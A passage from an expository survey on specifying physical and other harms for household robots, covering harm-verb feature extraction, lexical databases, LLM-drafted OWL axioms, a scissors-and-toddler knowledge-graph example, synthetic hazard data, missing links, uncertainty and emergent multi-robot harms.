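The test also shows that the method handles omissions poorly. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient and an eldercare robot that fails to bring water both do harm by omission, and the verbs that readily take omissions as subjects are the thin ones. Thick harm verbs work best for harms that involve contact, force or heat, which are also among the easier harms to sense. For neglect, the designer will need another source of features.

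### From a verb to a list of features

Jebari and Greenberg look for four kinds of information in a harm verb: objects, properties, mechanisms and contextual conditions. An analyst could extract them as follows.

1. Collect candidate verbs. *2.5.3 Injure*, part of a questionnaire for collecting vocabulary, offers a starting list with separate groups for injuries from being cut ("lacerate", "stab"), hit ("bludgeon", "crush") and burned ("scald").
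2. Apply the absence test and set aside verbs that specify no mechanism.
3. Decide whether the verb nearly always describes a harm when the victim is a person. "Strangle" and "poison" nearly always do. "Restrain" depends on the context.
4. Take a typical case and change one feature at a time until the verb no longer applies. Any feature whose removal has this effect goes on the list.
5. Mark whether the robot can sense each feature, infer it from other information, or know it only if a person supplies it.

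The fourth step can turn up features that a designer might overlook. If a robot arm presses on someone's hand in open air, the hand moves away, so the arm pushes it but doesn't crush it. With a wall behind the hand, the same motion can crush it. "Crush" therefore requires a second surface, or something else that stops the hand from moving. A robot that measures only the force at its gripper has no warning that someone's hand is between the gripper and a wall.

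The third step matters because a purely mechanical description of "restrain" covers a seat belt, a physiotherapist steadying a leg and a carer tying a confused patient to a chair. All three hold a person's body and limit how it can move, but they differ in consent, purpose, authority and duration. For verbs like this, the specification can be used to identify the cases that need a decision, but the decision has to come from a rule with "unless" clauses. "Puncture" is another such verb, because nurses give injections and jewellers pierce ears.

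### A specification for "puncture"

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, developed a format that suits this purpose, although they designed it for judging text. Their "concept spec" contains one or more patterns. Each pattern is a sentence with slots, accompanied by definitions of its key terms, a list of values for each slot, and the theories that justify including it. A pattern for "puncture" might read: a [pointed object] presses on a [body surface] with enough [pressure] to pass through it, in a [setting]. Filled in for a household robot, the slots lead to a specification like this:

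| Kind of information | Feature | How the robot gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Something with a narrow tip, such as a skewer, needle or screwdriver | Sensed by camera, if the tip is in view |
| Object | A person's body, and the part nearest the tip | Sensed by camera |
| Property | The tip is stiff enough not to bend or crumple | Inferred from the kind of object and its material |
| Property | What covers the body at that point, such as bare skin, a sleeve or a glove | Sensed, with the thickness of the covering inferred |
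| Mechanism | The tip and the body are moving towards each other | Sensed by tracking both over time |
| Mechanism | The pressure at the tip is more than the surface can withstand | Inferred from the measured force and the estimated size of the tip |
| Result | The tip has gone through the surface, to some depth | Inferred from the movement of the object and a sudden drop in resistance |
| Context | The purpose of the act, such as an injection | Told, or guessed from the setting |
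| Context | Whether the person has consented | Told |
| Context | Conditions that make the wound worse, such as blood-thinning medication | Told |

The pressure row shows why measured force is not enough to tell a nudge from a stab. Pressure is force divided by the area over which it acts, p = F/A. A push of 10 newtons through a flat pad of one square centimetre produces 100 kilopascals, while the same push through a tip of a tenth of a square millimetre produces 100 megapascals, a thousand times as much. The force sensor in the robot's wrist gives the same reading both times, so the robot has to rely on its estimate of the tip's size to distinguish them. That estimate is likely to be poor when the gripper hides the tip.

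The specification records a puncture whether or not someone has authorised it, so a vaccination counts as a small, local, authorised harm, like a surgeon's incision.

"Poison" produces a specification that is much harder for sensors to use. The objects are a substance and a person. The properties include the substance's toxicity and the dose, which depends partly on what the person has already taken. The mechanism is chemical, happens inside the body and may take hours to show any effect. A robot can read the label on a bottle of bleach and might infer danger if somebody has poured the contents into a drinking glass. But it cannot tell that a spoonful of medicine is the third in an hour unless it saw the first two or somebody tells it. The specification therefore leads to requirements for record-keeping, such as a medication log, more than for cameras.

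### What lexical databases record

Linguists have spent decades building databases of verbs, so an analyst might hope to find this work already done. FrameNet, a project at Berkeley, uses annotated example sentences to document how English words combine in meaning and syntax. In PropBank, a database of verb roles, the University of Colorado's entry *injure.01* links "injure" to the FrameNet frame Cause_harm. The entry lists three roles: whoever or whatever causes the injury, the injured entity, and the instrument or activity involved.

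These roles are useful, but most of them lack physical detail. The closest match to "puncture" is "stab", for which the University of Colorado's *Predicate* page lists a stabber, a victim or thing stabbed, and a sharp implement. A robot could look for sharpness, but the roles don't include pressure, clothing or the direction of movement, because people annotating sentences don't need them.

VerbNet, which groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour, is even less helpful. Its class *poison-42.2* contains 26 verbs, including "poison", "drown", "electrocute", "stab" and "strangle". VerbNet analyses them all as an agent causing an event, with the victim unharmed before it and harmed after it. This is reasonable for grammar, because the verbs fit similar sentences, but it omits the differences that a robot needs to know, since drowning and electrocution call for different sensors.

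An older version of the class, the University of Rochester's *poison-42.2*, also requires both the agent and the victim to be animate. If an engineer copied this restriction into a harm ontology, the reasoner could never conclude that a robot had stabbed someone, because a robot is not animate. The databases can supply verbs and some of the slots, but the analyst still has to add the physics and check for restrictions that suit grammar and make no sense for machines.

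### Language models as assistants

Working through hundreds of verbs by hand would be slow, so Jebari and Greenberg propose that human analysts use large language models as assistants. A model could suggest verbs, list the features each one implies, invent cases in which the verb would or wouldn't apply, and draft the formal axioms. Researchers have tested models on comparable work, but not yet on harm verbs and household robots.

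Agarwal and colleagues tested two ways of having OpenAI's o3 model write concept specifications for hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. The first used a single prompt with instructions and the required format. In the second, more elaborate process, an agent reviewed the literature, simulated experts then proposed ways the concept shows up in text, and two more agents drafted and criticised the result. One human expert per concept then scored the specifications from 1 to 5, spending about 15 hours on the task.

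| Quality | Hate-based rhetoric, single prompt | Hate-based rhetoric, multi-agent | Digital empathy, single prompt | Digital empathy, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of definitions | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Connection to observable things | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

These scores are weak evidence, because each concept had only one scorer and the scorers were also co-authors. But the models did better at multiplying distinctions than at defining them clearly, and the multi-agent process did not reliably improve on the single prompt. The researchers also put two published, human-made accounts into the same format. Those scored only 1 or 2 on these qualities, partly because the original papers were in prose. They did better on provenance, which concerns whether a reader can trace the decisions and whether the sources are real, scoring 4 and 5 against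 3 and 2 for the multi-agent process. Provenance matters in a safety document because an accident investigator who asks why the specification for "puncture" omits knitting needles needs to find a person's reason.

Models may also interpret a word differently from the people who use it. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) compared what models do when a prompt contains a subjective phrase with what people expect, and found mismatches. A mismatch is unlikely for "puncture" but more likely for a verb such as "manhandle", where an analyst should check the model's feature list against cases that people have judged.

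### Errors in machine-written axioms

Goyal, Kamath and Sunder tested the translation of written rules into formal axioms in *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (2026). Experts at Siemens assess the risks of AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no attributes and 63 rules that connect the answers to hazards. One rule flags a risk of hallucination for any system that contains an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, translate such rules into OWL 2, a standard language for ontologies.

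The model first matched each attribute to terms in the ontology, then drafted an axiom for each rule. A reasoner checked that the draft was consistent, led to the expected conclusions in a test case, and had no unwanted side effects. If the draft failed, the error message went back to the model, which tried again. Human experts checked the matching and designed the test cases.

The model's first design used the same name for a category and for an individual hazard, and the reasoner rejected it. The second was consistent but turned the AI system into a kind of hazard. The third worked, by leaving the system as it was and linking it to the relevant hazard. Goyal and colleagues sorted the mistakes they met into five types, and each could occur just as easily in a harm ontology for a robot:

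| Type of error | What happened at Siemens | What it might look like in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| One name, two uses | The same name stood for a class and for an individual | "Puncture" names both a kind of harm and one particular wound |
| Wrong address | A small error in an address stopped part of the ontology from loading, without a warning | The list of sharp objects never loads |
| Unintended classification | A chatbot became a member of the class of hallucination hazards | A drawer with a knife in it becomes a kind of stab wound |
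| Label too general | The model labelled an output "modality" instead of "text", so the rules about text did not apply | The robot labels a skewer "utensil", so the rule about pointed objects does not apply |
| Files mixed together | General rules and facts about one project ended up in the same file | Facts about one family's kitchen end up in every robot |

Someone reading the file could partly see the wrong address, but not the other four types. The over-general label is the most worrying for a robot. It creates no contradiction for the reasoner to report. The reasoner just fails to conclude that the skewer is dangerous, and a missing warning is easily mistaken for safety.

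The model produced a first prototype in hours, where the researchers would have expected weeks, but every axiom needed at least one correction. After the corrections, 15 representative axioms matched expert judgement without error on two projects, an invented HR chatbot and a real voice assistant. The full set of 50 axioms flagged 42 hazards for the chatbot and 11 for the voice assistant. The test was small, and the researchers designed the chatbot to trigger as many rules as possible, which left only eight axioms that should not have flagged a hazard for it.

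Earlier studies that Goyal and colleagues review found a similar pattern: GPT-4 did well with vocabulary but poorly with complex axioms, and ontologies became less accurate as people took less part in building them. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested in all of this work, so the error rates probably overstate the problem today. But the output of stronger models still needs both kinds of checking. A reasoner can find contradictions and unwanted consequences in an axiom, whoever wrote it, but not a danger that nobody thought to include. At Siemens, experts had already written the rules, whereas an analyst of harm verbs has to discover them, and people have to judge whether the result is complete.

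### Separating the description from the evaluation

The method assumes that an analyst can extract a neutral description from a thick word. The philosopher John McDowell argued that this is impossible for concepts of value. If "cruel" consisted of a neutral description plus a negative evaluation, someone with no grasp of the evaluation could learn the description and apply the word correctly. McDowell thought this person would fail, because applying the word to new cases requires understanding its evaluative point. If he was right, a robot would fail too, since it has little or no such understanding.

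The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* illustrates the difficulty with examples from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations, but it is hard to say what these acts share without using the word "cruel". The pain of a spinal tap, meanwhile, isn't cruel. Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the entry, has replied that "pain" may be just as hard to define in other terms, although it is not an evaluative word, so the lack of a neutral definition doesn't prove that evaluation is part of a word's meaning. This is a good reply to McDowell, but it still leaves an engineer without a definition.

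A more practical reply is that a robot doesn't need a full definition. Even if no neutral description captures all and only the cases of a thick concept, some neutral conditions are plausibly necessary. An act is rude only if it causes offence, and an object punctures a hand only if it makes a hole in it. A robot can check for these necessary conditions and accept some false alarms, while people write the exceptions.

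This works better the more the necessary conditions exclude. The conditions for "puncture" exclude nearly everything that happens in a kitchen, but those for "humiliate" exclude very little, since almost any remark made in front of other people might qualify. A robot that treated every such remark as a warning sign would be useless. McDowell's objection therefore has little force against the bodily harms, but it is a serious problem for the emotional and reputational harms that Hutler and colleagues also want to include.

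Philosophers also dispute whether a description can commit someone to an evaluation. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and hence condemn it. Critics point to words whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, an overt sexual display would have to be lewd and therefore bad, yet plenty of people accept that something is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad. An analyst who added "corrupt" or "defile" to the list of harm verbs would face the same problem. The features might be observable, but the axiom declaring them harmful would impose one group's morality on everyone in the house. Writing the evaluation as a separate axiom lets a reviewer remove it without changing the description.

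### Verbs in other languages

An ontology built from English verbs may miss distinctions that other languages make. In ConceptNet, a multilingual database of word meanings, the page *en harm (v)* matches one bodily sense of "harm" with at least four Indonesian verbs and several Japanese ones, including 傷つける (to wound) and 害する (to damage, as in damaging one's health). Danish has fewer words here than English. ConceptNet gives "skade" for "harm", and DanNet's *injure • wound* matches "injure" and "wound" with a sense of the same Danish word.

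Differences between languages in their harm verbs may matter less than they seem to for bodily injuries. A skewer goes through skin in the same way whatever onlookers call it, and an analyst can collect verbs from several languages and keep every feature that any of them encodes. But multilingual databases often borrow their structure from English. The Humboldt University of Berlin's *Predicate* page for the Chinese verb 伤害, for example, takes its roles from the English verb "hurt", so a Chinese distinction that English lacks would not appear there. The analyst should therefore ask native speakers about features directly, without asking for translations first.

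Evaluations transfer less well between cultures than mechanisms do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many thick concepts carry culture-specific information. For example, it says that societies may differ over what counts as courage, and that "noble" serves its purpose within a particular kind of honour culture. "Dishonour" and "shame" plausibly vary in the same way. A robot sold in several countries could use one specification for "puncture" everywhere, but its makers would have to consult local people about insults, privacy and touch.

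### Harms without a verb

Some harms, including some very old ones, have no verb of their own. *2.5.3 Injure* lists "heatstroke" and "frostbite" as nouns, and English has no ordinary verb for giving somebody either. An analyst who searched only for verbs would miss heatstroke, which a robot that controls the heating in an old person's flat must account for.

The simplest remedy is to start with the injury and ask how it comes about. For heatstroke, the relevant factors are air temperature, humidity, clothing, exertion, age and time, most of which a robot can sense or infer. This approach also recovers harms by omission, since one cause could be that the robot left the heating on. But a noun like "heatstroke" contains less information about the mechanism than a thick verb would, so the analyst has to get the rest from medicine.

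Incident reports are another source. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* began with ten categories from an existing scheme and added three: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model rates each incident on a five-point scale for every category, and it agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. So a model can help sort reports into known categories, but identifying new harms requires noticing when a report fits none of them and the list needs another entry. Incident reports also arrive only after somebody has been hurt, and the tracker leaves out harms that build up across many small events.

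Existing vocabulary can also restrict who counts as a victim. VerbNet's older class of killing and wounding verbs admits only animate victims. Khan and Prithula start from the victims instead. Their classification includes marginalised groups, cultural expression and ecosystems, and they show how ethical theories weigh these differently. With this classification, a gardening robot's designer would list a pond as something to protect, which they could not learn from studying verbs like "stab" and "strangle". *Bias in ontologies* (2021) describes what such an addition involves, using an ontology of ethical theories that recognises four kinds of being that can be owed moral consideration. To include robots as a fifth, an engineer has to create the new kind and add axioms that separate it from humans, other animals and nature. Without such a change, the reasoner cannot represent harm to anything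 outside the four kinds.

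## Linking objects, hazards and vulnerable people in a graph

A feature specification covers one kind of harm. A robot in a kitchen has to consider many kinds at once, for several people and dozens of objects, so it needs a way to work out which specifications apply to each of them. Hutler and colleagues describe a knowledge graph for this purpose, which one of them was developing in 2023, but they report no test of it.

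The design adapts graphs that researchers use to work out, from an image, what someone could do with the objects in it. The harm version adds the relationships needed to infer which objects are dangerous, and it works in four steps:

1. Computer vision labels the objects in the scene and their attributes, such as a pointed tip.
2. The robot follows links in the graph from those attributes to potential hazards.
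3. Computer vision also identifies the people present and their particular vulnerabilities.
4. The robot follows links from the vulnerabilities to the same set of hazards, which shows who is open to which hazard.

The graph therefore combines general facts, which designers enter in advance, with facts about the scene, which change from second to second. Existing software can supply some of the facts about the scene. Johns Hopkins APL's *ConceptGraphs* describes a system that robots use to build a three-dimensional graph of their surroundings and tag the objects in it.

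Greenberg and Marble trace physical harms through human biology, but think other harms depend mainly on the victim being a person. This makes physical vulnerabilities easier to record, because a designer can state once that human skin punctures and the reasoner will apply it to everyone in the house. But a camera cannot show that a child is allergic to nuts. Somebody has to enter such facts, and the robot then stores part of the family's medical records.

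### Scissors, an adult and a toddler

Hutler and colleagues hold that dangerousness is not an intrinsic property of an object. It is an inference that relates an attribute of the object to a person's vulnerability and exposure. They describe the inference in prose, and one way to write it as a rule is:

HasAttribute(o, a) ∧ Hazard(a, e, h) ∧ Vulnerable(p, e, h) ∧ Exposed(p, o, e) → DangerousTo(o, p, h)

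Here o is an object, a an attribute, p a person, e a kind of exposure and h a kind of harm. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "therefore". The formula means that an object is dangerous to a person if it has an attribute that can cause a certain harm through a certain kind of exposure, and the person is both vulnerable to that harm and exposed to the object in that way.

Suppose a pair of scissors lies on a low table. Anna, an adult, and Leo, a toddler, are both sitting within reach.

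| No. | Fact or conclusion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HasAttribute(scissors, pointed) | Vision |
| 2 | Anna is an adult human and Leo is a toddler | Vision |
| 3 | Exposed(Anna, scissors, within reach) | Vision |
| 4 | Exposed(Leo, scissors, within reach) | Vision |
| 5 | Hazard(pointed, within reach, puncture) | Graph |
| 6 | Toddlers are vulnerable to punctures from pointed things within reach, because they grab them with no sense of the danger | Graph |
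| 7 | Vulnerable(Leo, within reach, puncture) | Follows from 2 and 6 |
| 8 | DangerousTo(scissors, Leo, puncture) | Follows from 1, 4, 5 and 7 |

The robot does not conclude the same about Anna, although she is just as close to the scissors, because the graph does not list adults as vulnerable to pointed things that merely lie within reach.

Now Anna asks for the scissors. The robot picks them up and carries them towards her, points first. Leo can no longer reach them, so fact 4 stops being true and conclusion 8 lapses. Meanwhile, the robot can draw a new conclusion:

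| No. | Fact or conclusion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Exposed(Anna, scissors, in the path of the point) | Vision |
| 10 | Hazard(pointed, in the path of the point, puncture) | Graph |
| 11 | All humans are vulnerable to punctures from a point moving towards them | Graph |
| 12 | Vulnerable(Anna, in the path of the point, puncture) | Follows from 2 and 11 |
| 13 | DangerousTo(scissors, Anna, puncture) | Follows from 1, 9, 10 and 12 |

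Because the scissors have not changed, a database that stored "dangerous" as a property of scissors would return the same answer for both people at both moments. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* describes a case like the second one, in which someone tells a kitchen robot standing behind a chef to lift a knife and walk forward. Each action is ordinary, and the danger comes from where the chef is. A project at Carnegie Mellon University contrasts pouring water into a cup with pouring it near a power outlet.

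The object in the rule can also be the robot itself. Greenberg and Marble mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger at the Moscow Open. A graph that listed only household objects could not represent that accident, so designers also have to enter the robot's arm and gripper, with their attributes.

A robot that can infer that something is dangerous to someone still needs a way to decide what to do about it. Hutler and colleagues think a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but may have no responsibility for harm that a competent adult risks by choice. If Anna decides to open a tin with the scissors, the robot can infer the danger without having to take the scissors away. What it should do depends on its sphere of responsibility, which designers have to specify separately.

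### Affordances and dispositions

Robots already use ontologies with a similar structure to reason about what they can do with objects. The central idea is "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Roboticists have concentrated on the good. *Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities* (Dussard, Sarthou and Clodic, 2023) quotes Gibson's definition and notes that they have mostly applied the idea to handling objects and predicting actions.

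Dussard and colleagues suggest describing an affordance as a combination of the robot's capabilities, the object's dispositions and any limits that apply, such as the greatest weight the robot can lift. A disposition belongs to the object, so a mug with a handle is graspable even when nobody is there to grasp it. The rule for dangerousness has the same form, with a person's vulnerability in place of the robot's capability. For example, a robot with a gripper can use a sharp blade to cut things, and the same blade is dangerous to people because their skin can be cut.

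Their ontology also infers capabilities from parts. A robot with a camera and object-tracking software can locate objects, and if it also has a hand, it can point at them. Tools add capabilities in the same way, so a robot that picks up a screwdriver gains the capability to drive screws. A harm graph could use this inference to update its list of hazards as soon as a robot picks up a knife and gains the capability to stab someone.

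In *Towards a Knowledge Engineering Methodology for Flexible Robot Manipulation in Everyday Tasks*, Kümpel, Töberg and colleagues built and tried out an ontology of this kind for cutting fruit, vegetables and bread. In a typical entry, a food has the disposition "cuttability", which allows the task of cutting, and only a knife can serve as the tool. They sorted 13 cutting verbs into six groups that differ in features such as the position and number of cuts. Quartering belongs to a group that requires halving the food and then cutting each half through the middle.

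They then told a simulated robot, which ran the same control software as a real one, to quarter an apple. The robot had a general plan for cutting and queried the ontology eleven times to fill in the details, such as which tool to use, where to cut and whether another task had to come first. It quartered the apple, which shows that a robot can turn stored facts about objects into movements for a task that its general plan does not spell out. The test shows little about perception, because the objects were in plain view and had the same names as the concepts in the ontology. It was also qualitative, with no success rate over many trials.

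The food-cutting ontology has eleven types of relation, and none involves a person who might get hurt. The closest is edibility, which the researchers record as a property of each part of a food. This works for the core of an apple, but a nut is edible for one child and could kill another, so a harm graph would have to make edibility a relation between the food and the eater. Kümpel and colleagues also chose their verbs to suit the task. They collected verbs for cutting from the databases FrameNet, VerbNet and WordNet, then removed those that did not suit cooking, such as "amputate", which a harm ontology would need to keep.

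### From a list of hazards to training data

A catalogue of hazards can be used to build a graph, or to generate training data from which the robot's neural networks learn to recognise the hazards. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) sets out five steps for generating this data. Its example is a humanoid robot that carries things for the teachers in a kindergarten, where a local policy requires anything placed on a table to be at least 10 cm from the edge.

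| Step | What the designers do | In the kindergarten |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assets | List everything worth protecting, in detail, without filtering or ranking | Children, staff, the robot, tables, floors and the institution's reputation |
| 2. Exposure modes | List the ways each asset could become open to harm, whatever the cause | An object could fall on a child, a drink could spill, or a child could reach out suddenly and collide with something |
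| 3. Hazard scenarios | Turn each exposure mode into specific events that someone can test | The robot puts a can 2 cm from the edge; a child runs past and bumps the table; the can falls |
| 4. Synthetic data | Build a 3D simulation, introduce the fault and generate thousands of labelled variations | A simulated classroom has various tables, cans and lighting, and each placement carries the label "safe placement" or "edge violation" |
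| 5. Fine-tuning | Train existing perception and control models further on these data | The models learn to find table edges and to overrule the robot's planner if a placement breaks the rule |

The second step, "exposure of a child to a falling object", combines the child's position under the table edge with the child's vulnerability to a falling can. The harm graph records these separately. Combining them loses little information when a can might hit someone's head, but more when hot soup might spill, because the harm then depends a good deal on whether the person underneath is a toddler or a teacher in a thick coat.

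Odinokov and Yavorskiy present the kindergarten as an illustration and report no measured result. They did not train a model, compare one with a robot that had simply been given the rule, or say how many scenes a designer would need. The policy is also set before the first of the five steps, so the steps do not explain why the margin is 10 cm rather than 5 or 20. Simulation could help designers choose the margin if they placed cans at different distances, had simulated children bump the table and recorded which cans fell. In the illustration, however, the simulation only supplies labels for a limit that somebody has already chosen.

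Another problem is that the labels depend only on a can's distance from the edge, although the simulated cans vary in weight. A heavy can 11 cm from the edge of a wobbly table surrounded by running children counts as safe, while an empty one at 9 cm in a locked classroom counts as a violation. A model trained on these labels would learn the kindergarten's rule, which again treats danger as a property of the object's placement. That may be good enough for a kindergarten, where a simple margin is easy to check and children are usually nearby, but it would not help the robot recognise a danger that the rule does not cover.

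### When a missing link looks like safety

Suppose nobody has linked small batteries to swallowing. The robot detects a button battery on the floor beside Leo, searches the graph for a hazard that connects them and finds none. In the ontology language OWL, the absence of a statement means only that its truth is unknown. But a query for hazards returns the same empty list whether a designer ruled the battery out or never considered it.

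Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues (2025) treat missing information about robots in a similar way in *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities*. They described four robots and two kitchen activities in an ontology called OntoBOT, then asked which robots could do what. Only TIAGo could prepare breakfast. HSR could tidy the kitchen but not serve the orange juice, because the researchers had found no report that it could pour and so recorded no such ability. If HSR can in fact pour, the mistake only leaves a capable robot unused. Missing information about hazards is more dangerous, because a robot that assumed a battery was safe when no hazard was recorded would leave a toddler alone with it.

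The OntoBOT study also shows how an error can go unnoticed when the final answer looks right. In the description of the robots, Stretch can hold objects but has no recorded ability to open drawers. In the results, it can open drawers but cannot hold objects. Stretch fails every step of both activities with either set of abilities, so the contradiction doesn't affect the answer.

To reduce the number of missing links, Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose listing assets exhaustively before anybody decides which ones matter. They also suggest that regulators could use the same synthetic data to test the finished robot. That would show whether the robot had learned what its designers listed, but a hazard missing from the list would be missing from both the training and the test. The testers need hazards from an independent source, such as accident records.

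Another option is to write rules that cover objects nobody has listed. Ertle's 2013 dissertation, *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, develops general "safety principles" meant to hold in situations the designers did not foresee. For example, a rule about small objects that fit in a child's mouth would cover button batteries, marbles and coins. Ertle still expected the robot's safety knowledge to be incomplete, and investigated whether robots could add to it by learning from human demonstrations, using ironing and safely stacking objects as test tasks.

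A robot may also lack a concept that a rule depends on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that robots that react to their surroundings have a fixed stock of concepts and cannot form new ones from experience. In *Hanging Around*, Pomarlan, De Giorgis and colleagues describe such robots as "trapped by their ontology" and offer a partial solution. Their simulated agent begins with no concept of a handle. It watches objects hanging from a hook, marks the parts of the image where object and hook touch, and saves these as examples of a new kind of part. It then retrains its vision on the examples and can afterwards recognise such parts and use them to plan how to hang something up or take it down.

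A robot that learned about parts this way might distinguish a knife's blade from its handle, which would help it pass the knife safely. But the agent learned about handles by watching successful cases of hanging. To learn about blades the same way, it would have to watch people cut themselves, at least in simulation. The agent also needed a description of "support" before it could look for the parts involved, so a designer would first have to describe cutting.

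Under all of these proposals, an empty list can still mean either "no danger" or "nothing known". A simple precaution is to make the robot distinguish between the two and require a recorded check for "no danger". It can then keep unknown objects away from Leo until someone has classified them. But homes are full of unfamiliar objects, and a family will soon lose patience with a robot that keeps asking about everyday items such as the post.

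### Uncertain labels

The rule for dangerousness treats every fact as certain, but computer vision produces guesses. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the scissors are pointed, 95% sure that Leo is a toddler and 80% sure that he can reach them. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three facts are true is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68%. A robot that acted only on conclusions with a probability of at least 70% would do nothing, even though each fact is likely. Each additional uncertain condition lowers the combined probability further, so a more precise description of a harm can make the robot less likely to act on it.

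A fixed certainty threshold is a poor choice because risk combines probability with severity. The robot should need much less certainty to move scissors away from a toddler's eyes than to move a blunt crayon.

Better labels would also help. Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose generating synthetic scenes with varied lighting, camera angles, obstructions and sensor noise. The simulation contains the correct label for every scene, even when the simulated camera's view is poor, so developers can train the model on hard cases without labelling them by hand. Whether this training carries over to a real kindergarten depends on how closely the simulation resembles one.

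Pomarlan and colleagues let the reasoning system direct the vision system. Their agent uses its ontology to generate specific questions, such as which objects are touching the hook or moving relative to it, and the vision system answers them. In a harm graph, the robot could use such questions to check the least certain condition in a rule. If it is unsure whether Leo can reach the scissors, it can measure his distance from them before it examines the far side of the room.

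A robot cannot discover some facts by looking, however carefully. According to the Carnegie Mellon project, lifting a rigid, closed box differs from lifting an open or flexible container with something in it. Where no added sensor can reveal such a fact, the robot has to ask or assume the worse case.

### Combinations of hazards

The scissors rule involves one object and one person, but many household dangers arise between two objects. A robot that puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove may start a fire, although the bowl and the stove are harmless apart. Ertle calls these dangers "object interaction hazards", which occur when something the robot is handling interacts with something nearby. In 2013, Ertle found that neither robotics research nor the relevant standards dealt with them.

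The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects. A kitchen with 50 objects contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Nobody will write a rule for each one, and most of the rules would be pointless because most combinations, such as a spoon beside a colander, pose little danger.

General rules reduce the number of combinations designers have to consider. If they describe objects by a dozen attributes, such as "hot", "flammable" and "wet", there are only 66 pairs of different attributes, however many objects the family buys. Ertle's procedure uses a matrix to identify hazards, then describes each one and makes a preliminary estimate of its risk. But general rules cause false alarms. "Keep hot things away from flammable things" would stop a robot from putting a saucepan on a wooden table, even if the pan were only warm.

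The robot can also limit its checks to combinations it is about to create. In Ertle's system, the robot predicts the situations its possible actions could lead to, and a separate component assesses their risks before the robot chooses a plan. If the robot intends to put the bowl on a worktop that already holds five other objects, it has five pairs to check instead of 1,225. Ertle demonstrated the system in simulations and an experiment with a real robot. The approach depends on correct predictions and still needs rules for dangers that involve more than two conditions, such as a wheelchair on a sloping floor at the top of a staircase.

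### Harm from robots that all work correctly

The harms discussed so far have traceable causes, such as a robot arm that moves past its limit and crushes something. Odinokov and Yavorskiy call this deterministic harm, and engineers can often anticipate it by testing the robot before use. They contrast it with emergent harm, which arises when many parts interact, even if each works as designed. Warehouse robots that each follow a sensible route can block one another until none can move. Delivery robots can change how pedestrians move through a city, and farm robots designed to increase yields can reduce soil biodiversity.

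A harm graph handles cases badly when objects are harmless individually but dangerous together. For example, ten delivery robots waiting outside a building might each be parked at a safe distance from everyone but together block the fire exit. No robot has an attribute that endangers anybody, so the rule for dangerousness doesn't flag any of them. A designer could add a node for the group and a link from "blocks an exit" to the people inside, but only if the designer already knows that robots tend to gather there.

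As a remedy, Odinokov and Yavorskiy suggest simulating many robots together, for example by generating thousands of warehouse layouts to train a model to recognise the early signs of a deadlock, or by running years of encounters between robots and pedestrians in a few hours. This could reveal patterns that no designer would think of. But it does not fit easily into their five steps, in which designers specify a fault and then introduce it into the simulation. When every robot is working correctly, there is no fault to introduce. Designers would instead have to let the simulation run and look for people who end up worse off. They would need to decide beforehand what to measure, because if they recorded only collisions and delivery times, they might never notice the fire exit.

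## What existing ontologies and harm catalogues contain

Designers who must decide what a robot should look out for can draw on existing work. The IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, has published an ontology of robot ethics, and several research groups and standards committees have compiled lists of harms. But the ontology contains little about harm, and a reasoner could use little of what is in the lists.

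### An ontology of robot ethics

The IEEE published the ontology standard IEEE 7007-2021 in November 2021. *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (Prestes, Houghtaling et al., 2021) presents it as a way for ethicists and engineers to communicate precisely. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini et al., 2023) explains how its parts fit together. The standard is more specific than an ontology of everything but more general than one for hospitals or floods, which designers have to add themselves.

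A small top-level ontology supplies the basic categories. It separates physical entities, which exist in space and time, from abstract ones. The physical entities include agents, documents, events and situations, where a situation is a part of reality that an agent can perceive. The abstract entities include properties, plans, norms and ethical theories. The ontology classes norms and ethical theories as "methods", meaning descriptions of processes. A norm is therefore a description of how to act, and an agent's plan may or may not satisfy it.

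Four further ontologies build on these categories. Houghtaling and colleagues illustrate them mostly with care robots that deliver medicine:

| Ontology | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and ethical principles | Norms, ethical theories, plans, and the situations in which an agent selects a plan | An elderly person refuses a dose, and the robot accepts the refusal on the principle of autonomy |
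| Data privacy and protection | Personal data, consent, access policies, and who controls the data | A patient consents to share a medical record with a hospital |
| Transparency and accountability | Explanations, their audience, and the data behind them | A head nurse asks why a dose is late, and the robot reports that another nurse cancelled the order |
| Ethical violation management | Violations of norms, how someone detects them, and who is responsible | A human operator judges that a late dose violated nonmaleficence, and someone traces the fault to a wrongly assembled part |

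Under this scheme, a robot acting alone can never bear responsibility. According to Prestes and colleagues, it can share responsibility only as part of a team that humans direct, and only for breaking an ethical norm, not a legal one.

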